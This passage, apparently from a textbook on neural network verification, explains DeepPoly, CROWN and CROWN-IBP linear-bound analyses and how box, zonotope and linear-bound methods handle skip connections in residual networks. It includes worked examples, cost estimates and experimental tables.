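In Example A, boxes prove one of the two robustness properties and zonotopes prove the other. An analysis with linear bounds can prove both without solving a linear program. The best-known analysis of this kind is DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. DeepPoly bounds every neuron from below and above by linear functions of earlier neurons, then bounds each neuron's range by substituting these functions backward through the network to the input.

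### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly gives each neuron v a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound and two numbers l and u with l ≤ v ≤ u. A linear bound is a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons from earlier layers. The concretization is the set of all assignments of values to the neurons that satisfy the linear bounds. Since l and u follow from the linear bounds, they don't shrink this set. DeepPoly stores them for use in the ReLU rule.

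DeepPoly allows exactly two linear constraints per neuron, a lower and an upper bound, whereas general polyhedra allow any number, which can grow exponentially during the analysis. For a neuron in an affine layer, both bounds equal the bias plus the weighted sum of its inputs, so the affine rule is exact.

### The ReLU rule

Let x again be the input of a ReLU and y its output. If l ≥ 0, both linear bounds on y are x, and if u ≤ 0, both are 0. For an unstable ReLU the rule is

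αx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α in [0, 1].

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), as does the upper line of the DeepZ band. Linear bounds leave the slope of the lower line free, whereas a zonotope needs two parallel lines, which fixes that slope at u/(u − l).

DeepPoly considers only the slopes α = 0 and α = 1 and uses the one that gives the smaller area between the lines. With α = 0 the lines enclose a triangle of area ½u(u − l), and with α = 1 the area is ½(−l)(u − l). DeepPoly therefore sets α = 0 if u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise. The smaller triangle's area is at most that of the DeepZ band, which is −ul, and the two are equal only when u = −l. For l = −1 and u = 9, the triangle has area 5 and the band has area 9.

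Using both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, gives a still smaller shape, with half the area of the DeepZ band. DeepPoly does not use it because the number of constraints would grow exponentially. A neuron that adds p unstable ReLUs with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination of lower lines.

The soundness proof takes two short case distinctions. Let l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u.

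- Lower line: if x < 0, then αx ≤ 0 = ReLU(x). If x ≥ 0, then αx ≤ x = ReLU(x), because α is at most 1.
- Upper line: if x < 0, then u(x − l)/(u − l) ≥ 0 = ReLU(x), because x ≥ l. If x ≥ 0, then u(x − l) − x(u − l) = −l(u − x) ≥ 0, and dividing by u − l shows that the line is at least x.

Every true pair of input and output therefore satisfies the new constraints, as soundness requires. The proof assumes that x lies between l and u everywhere in the shape, so each rule has to store numbers that the linear bounds imply. With α = 1, the line y ≥ x alone allows values down to l, so DeepPoly records l as the lower bound on y, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number.

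### Back-substitution

To bound the range of an affine neuron, back-substitution starts from its exact formula and replaces the neurons in it with their own linear bounds, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. Inserting the ranges of the previous layer into the formula would only repeat the box rule.

Suppose the current lower bound on a neuron or a margin is A·h + s, where h = ReLU(z) is the output vector of a ReLU layer with input vector z, A is a row vector of coefficients, and s is a constant.

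1. Replace each neuron in h according to the sign of its coefficient. A positive coefficient takes the neuron's lower bound. A negative coefficient takes its upper bound, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
2. Collect the terms. Let A⁺ and A⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of A, with zeros elsewhere. Let D_α and D_λ be diagonal matrices of the lower and upper slopes, and let t hold the constants of the upper lines. The new bound is (A⁺D_α + A⁻D_λ)z + A⁻t + s.
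3. Write this as A′z + s′ and insert the affine layer z = Wh′ + b, where h′ holds the outputs of the layer before. This gives (A′W)h′ + A′b + s′.
4. Repeat these steps until the bound has the form A·x′ + s, with x′ the network's input.
5. Take the minimum over the ball, which is A·x + s − ε·Σ|Aᵢ|. On a clipped ball, use each pixel's lower end where the coefficient is positive and its upper end where it is negative.

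Computing an upper bound takes the same steps, except that step 1 exchanges the two linear bounds and step 5 takes the maximum. Each replacement can only lower a lower bound or raise an upper bound, so the result is sound.

The analysis can process a whole layer at once by giving A one row per neuron, so Müller and colleagues describe the main step as a matrix multiplication. Their version also computes a range at every layer it passes on the way back, using the l and u stored there, and keeps the tightest range.

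### Example A with linear bounds

In Example A, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2]. Both ReLUs are unstable, with u = −l, so DeepPoly sets α = 0:

0 ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ ½a + 1
0 ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ ½b + 1

Both ReLUs have the coefficient 1 in c. The lower bounds therefore give c ≥ 0, and the upper bounds give

c ≤ ½a + ½b + 2 = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

DeepPoly bounds c to [0, 3], compared with [0, 4] for boxes and [−1, 3] for zonotopes. The exact range is [0, 2]. Since DeepPoly's bounds keep c at least 0.5 below 3.5 and 0.5 above −0.5, it proves both robustness properties, as the constrained zonotopes do.

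The remaining error comes from the upper lines. For instance, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, b and ReLU(b) are both 0, but the upper line for ReLU(b) equals 1.

Singh and colleagues use this network as the first half of a larger example. They add the neuron d = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) and two output scores, c + ReLU(d) + 1 and ReLU(d). Back-substitution from the difference of the scores gives a margin of at least 1, whereas computing a separate range for each score would allow a margin as low as −1.

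### Why every layer needs its own back-substitution

The lines in the ReLU rule depend on the numbers l and u. DeepPoly therefore has to run a back-substitution for every affine layer whose outputs enter ReLUs, starting with the earliest, before it runs the one from the margins.

Suppose Example A continues with ReLU(c − 3.5). Back-substitution gives c ≤ 3, so this ReLU's input is at most −0.5 and its output is exactly 0. With the box range [0, 4] for c, the input would range over [−3.5, 0.5], so the ReLU would count as unstable and its upper line would be c/8. Even if the final back-substitution used c ≤ x₁ + 2, the upper bound on ReLU(c − 3.5) would be 3/8 instead of 0. A precise final pass therefore cannot undo the errors caused by loose ranges in the middle of a network.

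Storing each neuron's bound in terms of the inputs and reusing it in later layers takes less computation, but it loses cancellations. Suppose the network adds c and d. The sum is 2·ReLU(a), and back-substitution from the sum gives the exact upper bound of 4. The stored bounds are c ≤ x₁ + 2 and d ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1, and adding them gives a looser bound of 5. The bound on c replaces ReLU(b) with its upper line and the bound on d replaces it with its lower line, so the two occurrences no longer cancel.

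In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reusing stored expressions. They built Neuton, a compiler that turns short descriptions of an analysis into fast programs, and ran eight analyses on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. An analysis that reused stored expressions was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the networks, but it proved 53 per cent of properties on average, compared with 74 per cent for DeepPoly.

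### The cost

Consider a network with n affine layers of N neurons each. Back-substitution from layer ℓ starts with an N × N matrix of coefficients, one row per neuron. For each earlier affine layer, it multiplies this matrix by another N × N matrix, which takes on the order of N³ operations. A ReLU layer only rescales the columns and updates the constants, which takes on the order of N². Layer ℓ therefore costs (ℓ − 1)N³, and the sum over all layers is

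N³(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = N³·n(n − 1)/2,

which is O(n²N³).

An ordinary run of the network takes nN² multiplications, so DeepPoly takes on the order of nN times as long. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, an ordinary run needs 10 million multiplications, while back-substitution needs 45 billion for the lower bounds and another 45 billion for the upper bounds. Memory is also a problem, since a full coefficient matrix between two layers of 65,536 neurons has 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Convolutions leave most of these entries at zero, which programs for graphics processors exploit.

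Back-substitution can also stop early, at an intermediate layer, and insert the ranges stored there. The Neuton experiments varied how many layers back it went. On some networks, going back more than a few layers did not improve precision, and on others back-substitution did not improve it at all. Limiting back-substitution in these cases made the analysis up to 139 times faster. Other networks needed back-substitution through all the layers, and Singh and colleagues found that how a network was trained did not predict whether it would need this.

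### CROWN

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) reached the same relaxation without defining an abstract domain. They wanted to find the largest radius on which they could guarantee a network's classification. Their method, CROWN, replaces each activation function with two lines and works backward through the network from the output to the input. This gives a pair of linear functions of the input that enclose each score, computed with the same matrix products as in back-substitution. Their estimate of the computational complexity is also the same, n²N³.

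CROWN's minimum over the ball has a closed form for other norms too. If the ball limits the p-norm of the change, the term ε·Σ|Aᵢ| becomes ε times the q-norm of A, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The largest provable radius has no closed form, because the slopes of the lines depend on ε. CROWN finds it by binary search, recomputing all the bounds for each candidate radius.

Fast-Lin, the earlier verifier that proved exactly as many properties as DeepZ, is the special case in which the lower line is parallel to the upper one. CROWN instead sets the lower line's slope α to 0 or 1 by area, as DeepPoly does, but when u = −l it chooses 1 where DeepPoly chooses 0. In Example A, this changes the lower bound to c ≥ a + b = 2x₁ ≥ −2, and the property in which c is the correct class's score becomes "unknown". If both ReLUs use the same α, the lower bound on c is −2α, so the parallel slope ½ gives −1, the same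 bound as the zonotope. Since the area rule does not depend on the property, later verifiers optimize α for each margin.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 images per network, each with one randomly chosen rival class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average provable radius in the maximum norm from 0.00823 to 0.00997 and the average time from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it raised the radius by 26 per cent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the time from 9 to 17 seconds. The two methods differ only in the slope of the lower line, so the larger radii come from that choice.

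Both methods also handle sigmoid and tanh, which are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the input interval lies on one side of zero, DeepPoly uses the line between the curve's end points as one of its two bounds, which a zonotope with parallel lines generally cannot do. CROWN does the same and uses tangents for the other bounds, finding the point of contact by binary search where necessary. For max pooling, DeepPoly's linear lower bound is the input with the largest lower bound, and its upper bound is a constant, the largest upper bound in the window. The rule is exact if one input is certain to be the largest.

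### CROWN-IBP

Most of CROWN's computation goes into bounding the ranges of the intermediate layers. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) presented CROWN-IBP, which computes these ranges with boxes and runs back-substitution only once, from the margins. They designed it for certified training, which has to recompute the bounds at every step.

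For k classes, the final pass computes k − 1 rows of coefficients instead of N, and each row takes about as much computation as an ordinary run. The boxes take two more runs, so the total is about k + 1 runs, or 11 for CIFAR-10. In the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, DeepPoly's lower bounds alone take as much computation as 4,500 runs. Convolutions are also easy to handle, because passing a few rows backwards through a convolution is a standard operation on graphics processors.

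With α = 0, CROWN-IBP gives the same range as DeepPoly in Example A, [0, 3], because boxes are exact after the first affine layer. The methods differ from the second layer on. For ReLU(c − 3.5), the upper bound is 3/8 with CROWN-IBP and 0 with DeepPoly. CROWN-IBP's loss of precision tends to grow with depth because the box ranges widen from layer to layer.

Linear bounds are not always tighter than boxes. Zhang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with box bounds and measured the verified error, the share of test images for which a method could not prove robustness.

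| Network trained with boxes | Boxes | CROWN | Parallel lines (as in Fast-Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

Linear bounds can be looser than boxes when the lower line has a positive slope α. With α = 0 at every unstable ReLU, both lines stay between 0 and u, and the bounds are never looser than those of boxes. With a positive α, the lower line falls below 0 for negative inputs, as in the DeepZ band, and boxes can be tighter. CROWN uses α = 1 for many ReLUs, and Fast-Lin uses a positive slope for every unstable one.

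### DeepPoly's first experiments

In 2019, Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on maximum-norm balls around test images. For each network, they used only the images among the first 100 that it classified correctly. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly, up to 4× |
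| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | DeepPoly, up to 2.5× |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | DeepPoly, over 2× |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | DeepPoly, up to 4.5× |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | DeepZ, 5× |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | DeepZ, 7× |

DeepPoly was faster and more precise than DeepZ on fully connected networks. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in two of the MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly at every radius, so its tighter ranges made later layers easier to analyse. The gap in precision was largest on a tanh network at ε = 0.015, where DeepZ proved 1 per cent of the properties and DeepPoly proved 94 per cent.

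DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ was smaller on the two convolutional networks in the table, which had undergone certified training. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.006, DeepPoly proved robustness on two percentage points more of the images than DeepZ but took about eight times as long, at 322 seconds per image. Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the many zero weights in convolutions, which DeepZ exploited better.

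"An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks" concludes that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors, but its own results include exceptions. On a small convolutional MNIST network with certified training, DeepZ proved slightly more properties for ε up to 0.10. At 0.12, DeepZ proved 53 per cent and DeepPoly 70 per cent. Neither method has to be more precise in every case, because DeepZ's parallel bounds have a slope between 0 and 1, which can suit a particular margin better than the slope of 0 or 1 that DeepPoly uses for its lower bound.

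The same paper contains the first robustness proof for rotations that interpolate between pixels. It covers one image of the digit 3, with every pixel changed by up to 0.001 and the result rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too large, so Singh and colleagues divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree and ran DeepPoly on each. The proof took about eight minutes.

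### Choosing between the four methods

The Neuton experiments compared all four methods on the same 32 networks and processor. Boxes had a mean precision of 23 per cent and DeepPoly 74 per cent. On most networks, boxes and CROWN-IBP were far less precise than the slower methods. The table gives geometric mean running times for batches of 10 or 100 images. Here k is the number of classes, q is the number of noise symbols, and a "run" is one ordinary evaluation of the network.

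| | Boxes | Zonotopes (DeepZ) | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored per neuron | Two numbers | A centre and up to q coefficients | Two numbers, plus k − 1 coefficients during the final pass | Two linear bounds and two numbers |
| Cost per image | About 2 runs | About q + 1 runs, where q grows with every unstable ReLU | About k + 1 runs | On the order of nN runs, or n²N³ operations |
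| Mean time in Neuton | 0.13 s | 4.70 s | 0.52 s | 7.58 s |
| Relations kept | None | Linear dependence through shared noise symbols | Linear dependence in the margins, none in the intermediate ranges | Linear dependence on earlier layers, for every range |
| Range of c in Example A | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] with α = 0 | [0, 3] |
| When to choose it | Training, very large networks, and networks trained with box bounds | Networks with few unstable ReLUs, or when a later step needs the shape of the output set | Training, or a quick first attempt when there are few classes | Networks on which the cheaper methods return "unknown", if time and memory allow |

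## Carrying bounds across skip connections

A residual block computes x + F(x), where the skip connection carries x around the branch F. The addition is affine, so it needs no approximation of its own. But x and F(x) can partly cancel because they depend on the same input. Zonotopes and linear bounds can represent this cancellation if the analysis combines the two paths correctly. Boxes cannot represent it, so in every block the interval width of x is added to that of F(x).

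### The addition with boxes

If a neuron of x lies in [l, u] and the matching neuron of F(x) lies in [l′, u′], interval addition places their sum in [l + l′, u + u′]. Writing rad for half the width of an interval, this means

rad(x + F(x)) = rad(x) + rad(F(x)).

The radius therefore never shrinks at an addition, even where F(x) cancels most of x. Only a ReLU after the addition can reduce it, by cutting off negative values. In a plain chain, by contrast, a layer with small weights shrinks the box. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives the simplest example of this loss of precision, in which boxes bound x − x by [−2, 2] for x between −1 and 1.

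An affine branch F(x) = Gx shows how much precision is at stake. Let r be the vector of radii of the box that enters the block. A domain that keeps linear relations treats the block as the single matrix I + G, while boxes treat the two paths separately:

linear relations: |I + G|r
boxes: (I + |G|)r

The two results differ only in the diagonal entries of G, through which a neuron affects its own successor. If Gᵢᵢ is negative, the box radius of neuron i is too large by 2·min(|Gᵢᵢ|, 1)·rᵢ. For example, if G = −½I, the block halves its input, so the true radius falls to r/2, but the box radius rises to 3r/2. After 16 such blocks, the number in ResNet-34, the box is 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) times as wide as the true range.

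The other entries of G cause losses over several blocks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study this effect in recurrent networks, which apply a similar update at every step of a long text. One of their examples uses the map

(x₁, x₂) → (0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, −0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂),

which rotates a point by 45 degrees and brings it about 15 per cent closer to the origin. Boxes multiply the radius by 1.2 at each step, so they grow without limit although the map contracts.

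The same map can be written as a residual block whose branch is (−0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, −0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂). If both neurons start with a radius of 1, the true radius after 16 blocks is 0.07. Box analysis gives 18.5 if it first merges each block into one matrix, and 65,536 if it adds the two paths as intervals. Merging is possible here only because the branch has no ReLU. A zonotope gives the exact radius without merging.

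### Growth over many blocks

Let R be the largest radius in the box that enters a block, and suppose that the box analysis of F returns radii of at most gR. After the addition, no radius exceeds (1 + g)R. If the branch consists of an affine layer W₁, a ReLU and an affine layer W₂, we can take g as the largest row sum of |W₂||W₁|, because a ReLU never widens an interval. A ReLU after the addition leaves the bound valid for the same reason. Over L blocks, the largest radius therefore grows at most by the factor

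(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)…(1 + g_L).

Without the skip connections, the factor would be g₁g₂…g_L. For 16 blocks with g = 0.5, the network without skips shrinks the radius at least 65,536-fold, whereas the residual network can enlarge it up to 657-fold. With g = 0.1, the residual network enlarges it at most 4.6-fold. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses a product of the same form as the residual network's factor to estimate how rounding errors travel through residual blocks. Its factors contain the norm of the branch's derivative, which allows for cancellation inside the branch, while g sums absolute values and so ignores cancellation.

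The product also limits the growth of the true range, so a large product does not by itself mean that boxes are imprecise. Multiplying it out gives 2^L terms, one for each path through the network, since a path can take either the skip connection or the branch in every block. Boxes can lose precision because they add the absolute contributions of all these paths, while in the network, contributions with opposite signs cancel. Xie and Alanwar prove a precise version of this for very small balls. They divide the margin that boxes lose by the loss that the margin's true derivative predicts. As the radius approaches zero, this ratio approaches the sum of the absolute derivatives along all paths divided by the absolute derivative of the margin, with the numerator and denominator each summed over the inputs.

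Boxes are exact if all the weights are non-negative, because no contributions can then cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines a network's tightness as the radius of the smallest correct output box divided by the radius that layer-by-layer analysis gives, so a tightness of 1 means that boxes are exact. For two consecutive weight matrices whose product has d rows and d columns, exactness requires a pattern of signs in which only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that for layers that only rotate or reflect their input, the computed box grows exponentially with depth relative to the smallest correct box.

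Certified training can limit this growth. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a plain convolutional network and three networks with skip connections. They used either boxes or, as in CROWN-IBP, linear bounds with box ranges in the middle layers. The table gives the verified error on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

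| Network | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: boxes | CIFAR-10: linear bounds | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255: boxes | Tiny ImageNet: linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 7 layers | 69.56% | 66.62% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 87.70% | 86.95% |
| DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 86.87% | 85.44% |

The networks with skip connections did slightly worse than the plain one on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Tiny ImageNet. They also differ from it in depth and width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skip connections. It also doesn't apply to ordinary training, because ordinary training does nothing to keep box bounds tight.

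### Example B

A block with one neuron is enough to compare the three domains. Call it Example B. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its branch is F(x) = −ReLU(x), and its output is

y = x − ReLU(x).

The output y equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is [−1, 0]. Suppose y is the score of a rival class and the correct class has a fixed score of 0.75. The margin is then at least 0.75, so the classification is robust.

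Boxes place x in [−1, 1] and −ReLU(x) in [−1, 0], so they bound y by [−2, 1]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the analysis returns "unknown". The value y = 1 is impossible, because it would require x = 1 and ReLU(x) = 0 at the same time.

For the zonotope, write x = η₁. The ReLU is unstable, with λ = ½ and μ = ¼, so

ReLU(x) = ½η₁ + ¼ + ¼η₂
y = η₁ − (½η₁ + ¼ + ¼η₂) = −¼ + ½η₁ − ¼η₂.

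This places y in [−1, 0.5], which leaves a margin of at least 0.25 and proves robustness.

With linear bounds, the ReLU satisfies αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½. Its coefficient in y is negative, so the upper bound on y uses the lower line:

y ≤ x − αx = (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α.

The proof succeeds exactly when α is above 0.25. The ReLU's input interval extends equally far on either side of zero, so DeepPoly sets α = 0, which gives y ≤ 1, and the proof fails. CROWN sets α = 1, which gives the exact bound y ≤ 0. In Example A, α = 0 was the better choice.

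| Method | Range of y for x in [−1, 1] | Correct score 0.75, rival score y | Range of y for x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [−1, 0] | robust | 0 |
| Boxes | [−2, 1] | unknown | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 0.5] | proved | 0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [−1, 1] | unknown | 0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−1, 0] | proved | 0 |

The last column separates the effect of the addition from that of the ReLU. For x between 0 and 1, the ReLU is stable and returns x, so y is always 0. Zonotopes and linear bounds give exactly 0. With boxes, subtracting [0, 1] from [0, 1] gives [−1, 1], which still fails to prove the property. The box rule for the ReLU is exact here, so all the lost precision comes from the addition.

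Boxes would succeed if the network computed x − ReLU(x) as −ReLU(−x). The two expressions are equal, but boxes bound the second exactly, by [−1, 0]. The precision of a box analysis therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

### Adding zonotopes

Adding two zonotopes correctly requires knowing which noise symbols they share. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, track these by giving each shared symbol a unique number. They designed the method for a more general shape, used to analyse control systems, but it also works for ordinary zonotopes.

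1. Keep a copy of the formulas for x at the start of the block, with the number of each noise symbol.
2. Pass the formulas through F. Affine layers keep the existing symbols, and every unstable ReLU adds one with an unused number.
3. At the addition, list all the symbols that occur on either path, and give a symbol the coefficient 0 wherever it is missing.
4. Add the centres, and add the coefficients of each symbol.

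In Example B, the skip path has coefficients (1, 0) for η₁ and η₂, and the branch has (−½, −¼). Their sum is (½, −¼), as above. The addition is exact and creates no new symbol.

Treating all the symbols on the two paths as different would still be sound, but the shared symbols would no longer cancel. The result would be the Minkowski sum of the two shapes, which adds every point of one to every point of the other. In Example B, it has a radius of 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 around the centre −¼, so y would lie in [−2, 1.5], which is even looser than the box.

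Partial sharing of errors gives results between those of full sharing and no sharing. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) illustrates this with a sum of the form AZ + Z, which has the same structure as a residual block with an affine branch. In a hybrid zonotope, the private errors of x cannot cancel at the addition unless the analysis converts them to shared errors before the block.

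Reducing the number of noise symbols can also destroy cancellation. Lemesle and colleagues merge symbols when a zonotope has too many. If the analysis does this inside the branch and replaces the old symbols with a new one, the result remains sound, but the skip path still uses the old symbols, so the terms can no longer cancel. Merging after the addition avoids this.

Giving different symbols the same number is much worse, because it makes the analysis unsound. Take two independent inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the output

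z = (ReLU(x₁) − 0.5x₁) − (ReLU(x₂) − 0.5x₂).

Each bracket equals half the absolute value of its input, so the true range of z is [−0.5, 0.5]. With x₁ = η₁ and x₂ = η₂, the first ReLU introduces the noise symbol η₃ and the second introduces η₄. The brackets become ¼ + ¼η₃ and ¼ + ¼η₄, and their difference, ¼η₃ − ¼η₄, also has range [−0.5, 0.5].

Suppose a program analyses the two brackets as separate branches, each with its own copy of the list of symbols. Both lists start with η₁ and η₂, so each branch stores its new symbol in column 3. If the program then subtracts the columns by position, the two new symbols wrongly cancel, and it returns z = 0. If z is the score of a rival class and the correct class has the fixed score 0.25, the program wrongly certifies a margin of 0.25. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z is 0.5 and the margin is −0.25.

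This error cannot occur at an identity skip, because the skip path adds no symbols and its columns correspond to the first columns of the branch. A program can therefore pass every test on ordinary residual blocks but fail on a network with ReLUs in two parallel branches. Numbering all new symbols from one counter for the whole network prevents the error.

### Back-substitution through two branches

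Back-substitution goes through the residual block from output to input. Suppose the current lower bound on a margin is A·y + s, where y = x + F(x).

1. Pass the coefficients A to both paths, which gives A·x + A·F(x) + s.
2. Substitute through the layers of F with the usual rules until the branch's part depends only on x. Together with s, it becomes A_F·x + s_F.
3. Add the coefficients of the two paths, which gives (A + A_F)·x + s_F.
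4. Continue with the layer that produced x.

For a linear branch, A_F = AG, so the coefficients of the two paths sum to A(I + G) and can cancel, as with zonotopes. They cancel only when the substitution reaches the start of the block. In Example B, stopping at the output of the ReLU and inserting the stored ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 1] would give the box result again. CROWN-IBP has this weakness at intermediate layers, because it computes all their ranges with boxes.

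*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) is an early paper that derives linear bounds for networks with arbitrary skip connections. It computes the bounds with a dual network, which runs from the output back to the input. The skip connections are reversed too, so where the original block splits into two paths, the dual network adds them. For an unstable ReLU, the method uses the slope u/(u − l) for both lines. In Example B this means α = ½, so the method gives y ≤ 0.5, the same upper bound as the zonotope.

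In convolutional networks, the two paths involve different numbers of neurons. If the branch has two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1 and the block's input has 64 channels, an output neuron depends on a 5 × 5 window of 1,600 input neurons through the branch, but on only one of them through the skip path. Müller and colleagues substitute through the two paths separately, then align the windows before adding the coefficients neuron by neuron, because adding the skip path's coefficient to the wrong neuron would give a bound for a different network.

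The analysis must add the coefficients from the skip path and the branch before substituting through an earlier ReLU. Suppose the block's input is h = ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 1, and the branch computes −h, so the block's output is always 0. Adding the coefficients at h gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the bound is exact. If the analysis instead substituted through the ReLU separately on each path, its upper bound would use the upper line ½z + ½ for h on the skip path and the lower line αz for h on the branch. With α = 0, the upper bound on the output would be 1.

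Adding stored bounds at the end of the block, instead of substituting back through it, causes the same loss.

Xu and colleagues turned the correct order into an algorithm for any network without loops. For each operation, the algorithm keeps a running total of the coefficients that reach it and a count of the later operations whose coefficients have not yet been added. It processes an operation only when the count reaches zero, so the total passed on includes every contribution. A program that processed the start of a block once, after receiving only the skip path's coefficients, would omit the branch's contribution and could return a false bound. Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns sound bounds if the rule for each operation is sound.

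The ranges of the ReLU inputs must also be computed in order, so Müller and colleagues visit a ReLU layer only after every layer it depends on, on both paths. Scepter, the 2026 system of Singh and colleagues, also treats the network as a graph without loops, and it completes a DeepPoly analysis of ResNet-50.

### ReLUs after the addition

In ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each addition, so a block returns ReLU(x + F(x)). The precision of the bounds on x + F(x) determines how many of these ReLUs count as unstable. If a ReLU follows Example B, its true output is always 0. Linear bounds with α = 1 place its input in [−1, 0], so the ReLU counts as stable and its output is bounded by exactly 0. A zonotope gives the input range [−1, 0.5], so the ReLU counts as unstable and needs another noise symbol. Boxes give the input range [−2, 1], which the ReLU reduces to [0, 1].

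These ReLUs also lie on the skip path from one block to the next, so the skip path from the first block to the last is not affine, even though each skip connection is. At an unstable ReLU between two blocks, the analysis should apply the zonotope approximation once and pass the same formula, including the new symbol, to both paths of the next block. If each path had its own new symbol, the approximation errors could not cancel at the next addition.

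### Projection shortcuts

Some blocks change the number of channels or the resolution, so x and F(x) have different sizes. In these blocks, the skip connection usually applies a 1 × 1 convolution P, called a projection shortcut, and the block computes Px + F(x). Since P is affine, the zonotope analysis applies it to the stored copy of x without adding a symbol. In back-substitution, the skip path contributes AP instead of A.

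With a projection P on the skip path and an affine branch G, linear relations give the radius |P + G|r, and boxes give (|P| + |G|)r. Boxes therefore lose precision wherever corresponding entries of P and G have opposite signs. With an identity skip, a single addition can lose precision this way only on the diagonal. In the growth bound, the largest row sum of |P| replaces the 1 in 1 + g, so a projection with small weights can shrink the box on the skip path.

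### Dense connections

Dense networks such as DenseNet give a layer the outputs of many earlier layers, joined into one vector. Joining vectors is exact in all three domains, provided that the zonotopes' symbols are aligned. The next affine layer then computes a weighted sum of these outputs. For inputs x and f(x) with weights W₀ and W₁, this is W₀x + W₁f(x) plus a bias. The terms can cancel just as in a residual block, and boxes again lose the cancellation.

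Wong and colleagues cover residual and dense networks with the same formula, in which each layer is a sum of functions of all earlier layers. In back-substitution, one layer's output can then receive coefficients from many later layers, and the algorithm has to collect them all before it substitutes for that output. A zonotope analysis has to keep each layer's formulas in memory until the last layer that uses them. Mirman and colleagues used hybrid zonotopes to verify their smaller networks, but only boxes for their DenseNet-100 because it has 4.5 million neurons.

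## Running the analysis on large residual networks

The rules for layers and skip connections apply to residual networks of any size, but a precise analysis of a large network can run out of memory or time. In 2021, Müller and colleagues ran DeepPoly on a ResNet-34 with almost a million neurons and proved robustness for 229 images. In 2026, Scepter completed a DeepPoly analysis of a ResNet-50 with 2.9 million neurons. A completed analysis produces bounds, which prove robustness only if the lower bound on every margin is positive.

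### What limits the size of the network

DeepPoly runs a separate back-substitution for every layer whose outputs enter ReLUs. In a plain chain of 34 affine layers, it substitutes through an affine layer 561 times. Most of these steps process one row of coefficients for each of many thousands of neurons. CROWN-IBP runs only the back-substitution from the margins, which has nine rows for CIFAR-10.

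The coefficients also take far more memory than the network's weights. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input and output channels has only 36,864 weights, because it uses the same weights at every position. When back-substitution passes a ReLU layer, it multiplies each coefficient by the slope for one neuron, so coefficients at different positions differ and need separate storage. Singh and colleagues calculate in their paper on Scepter that this multiplies the storage by the number of output positions, which is 1,024 for a 32 × 32 feature map. The 36,864 weights become about 38 million coefficients, and the number grows as back-substitution reaches earlier layers.

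### Dependence sets

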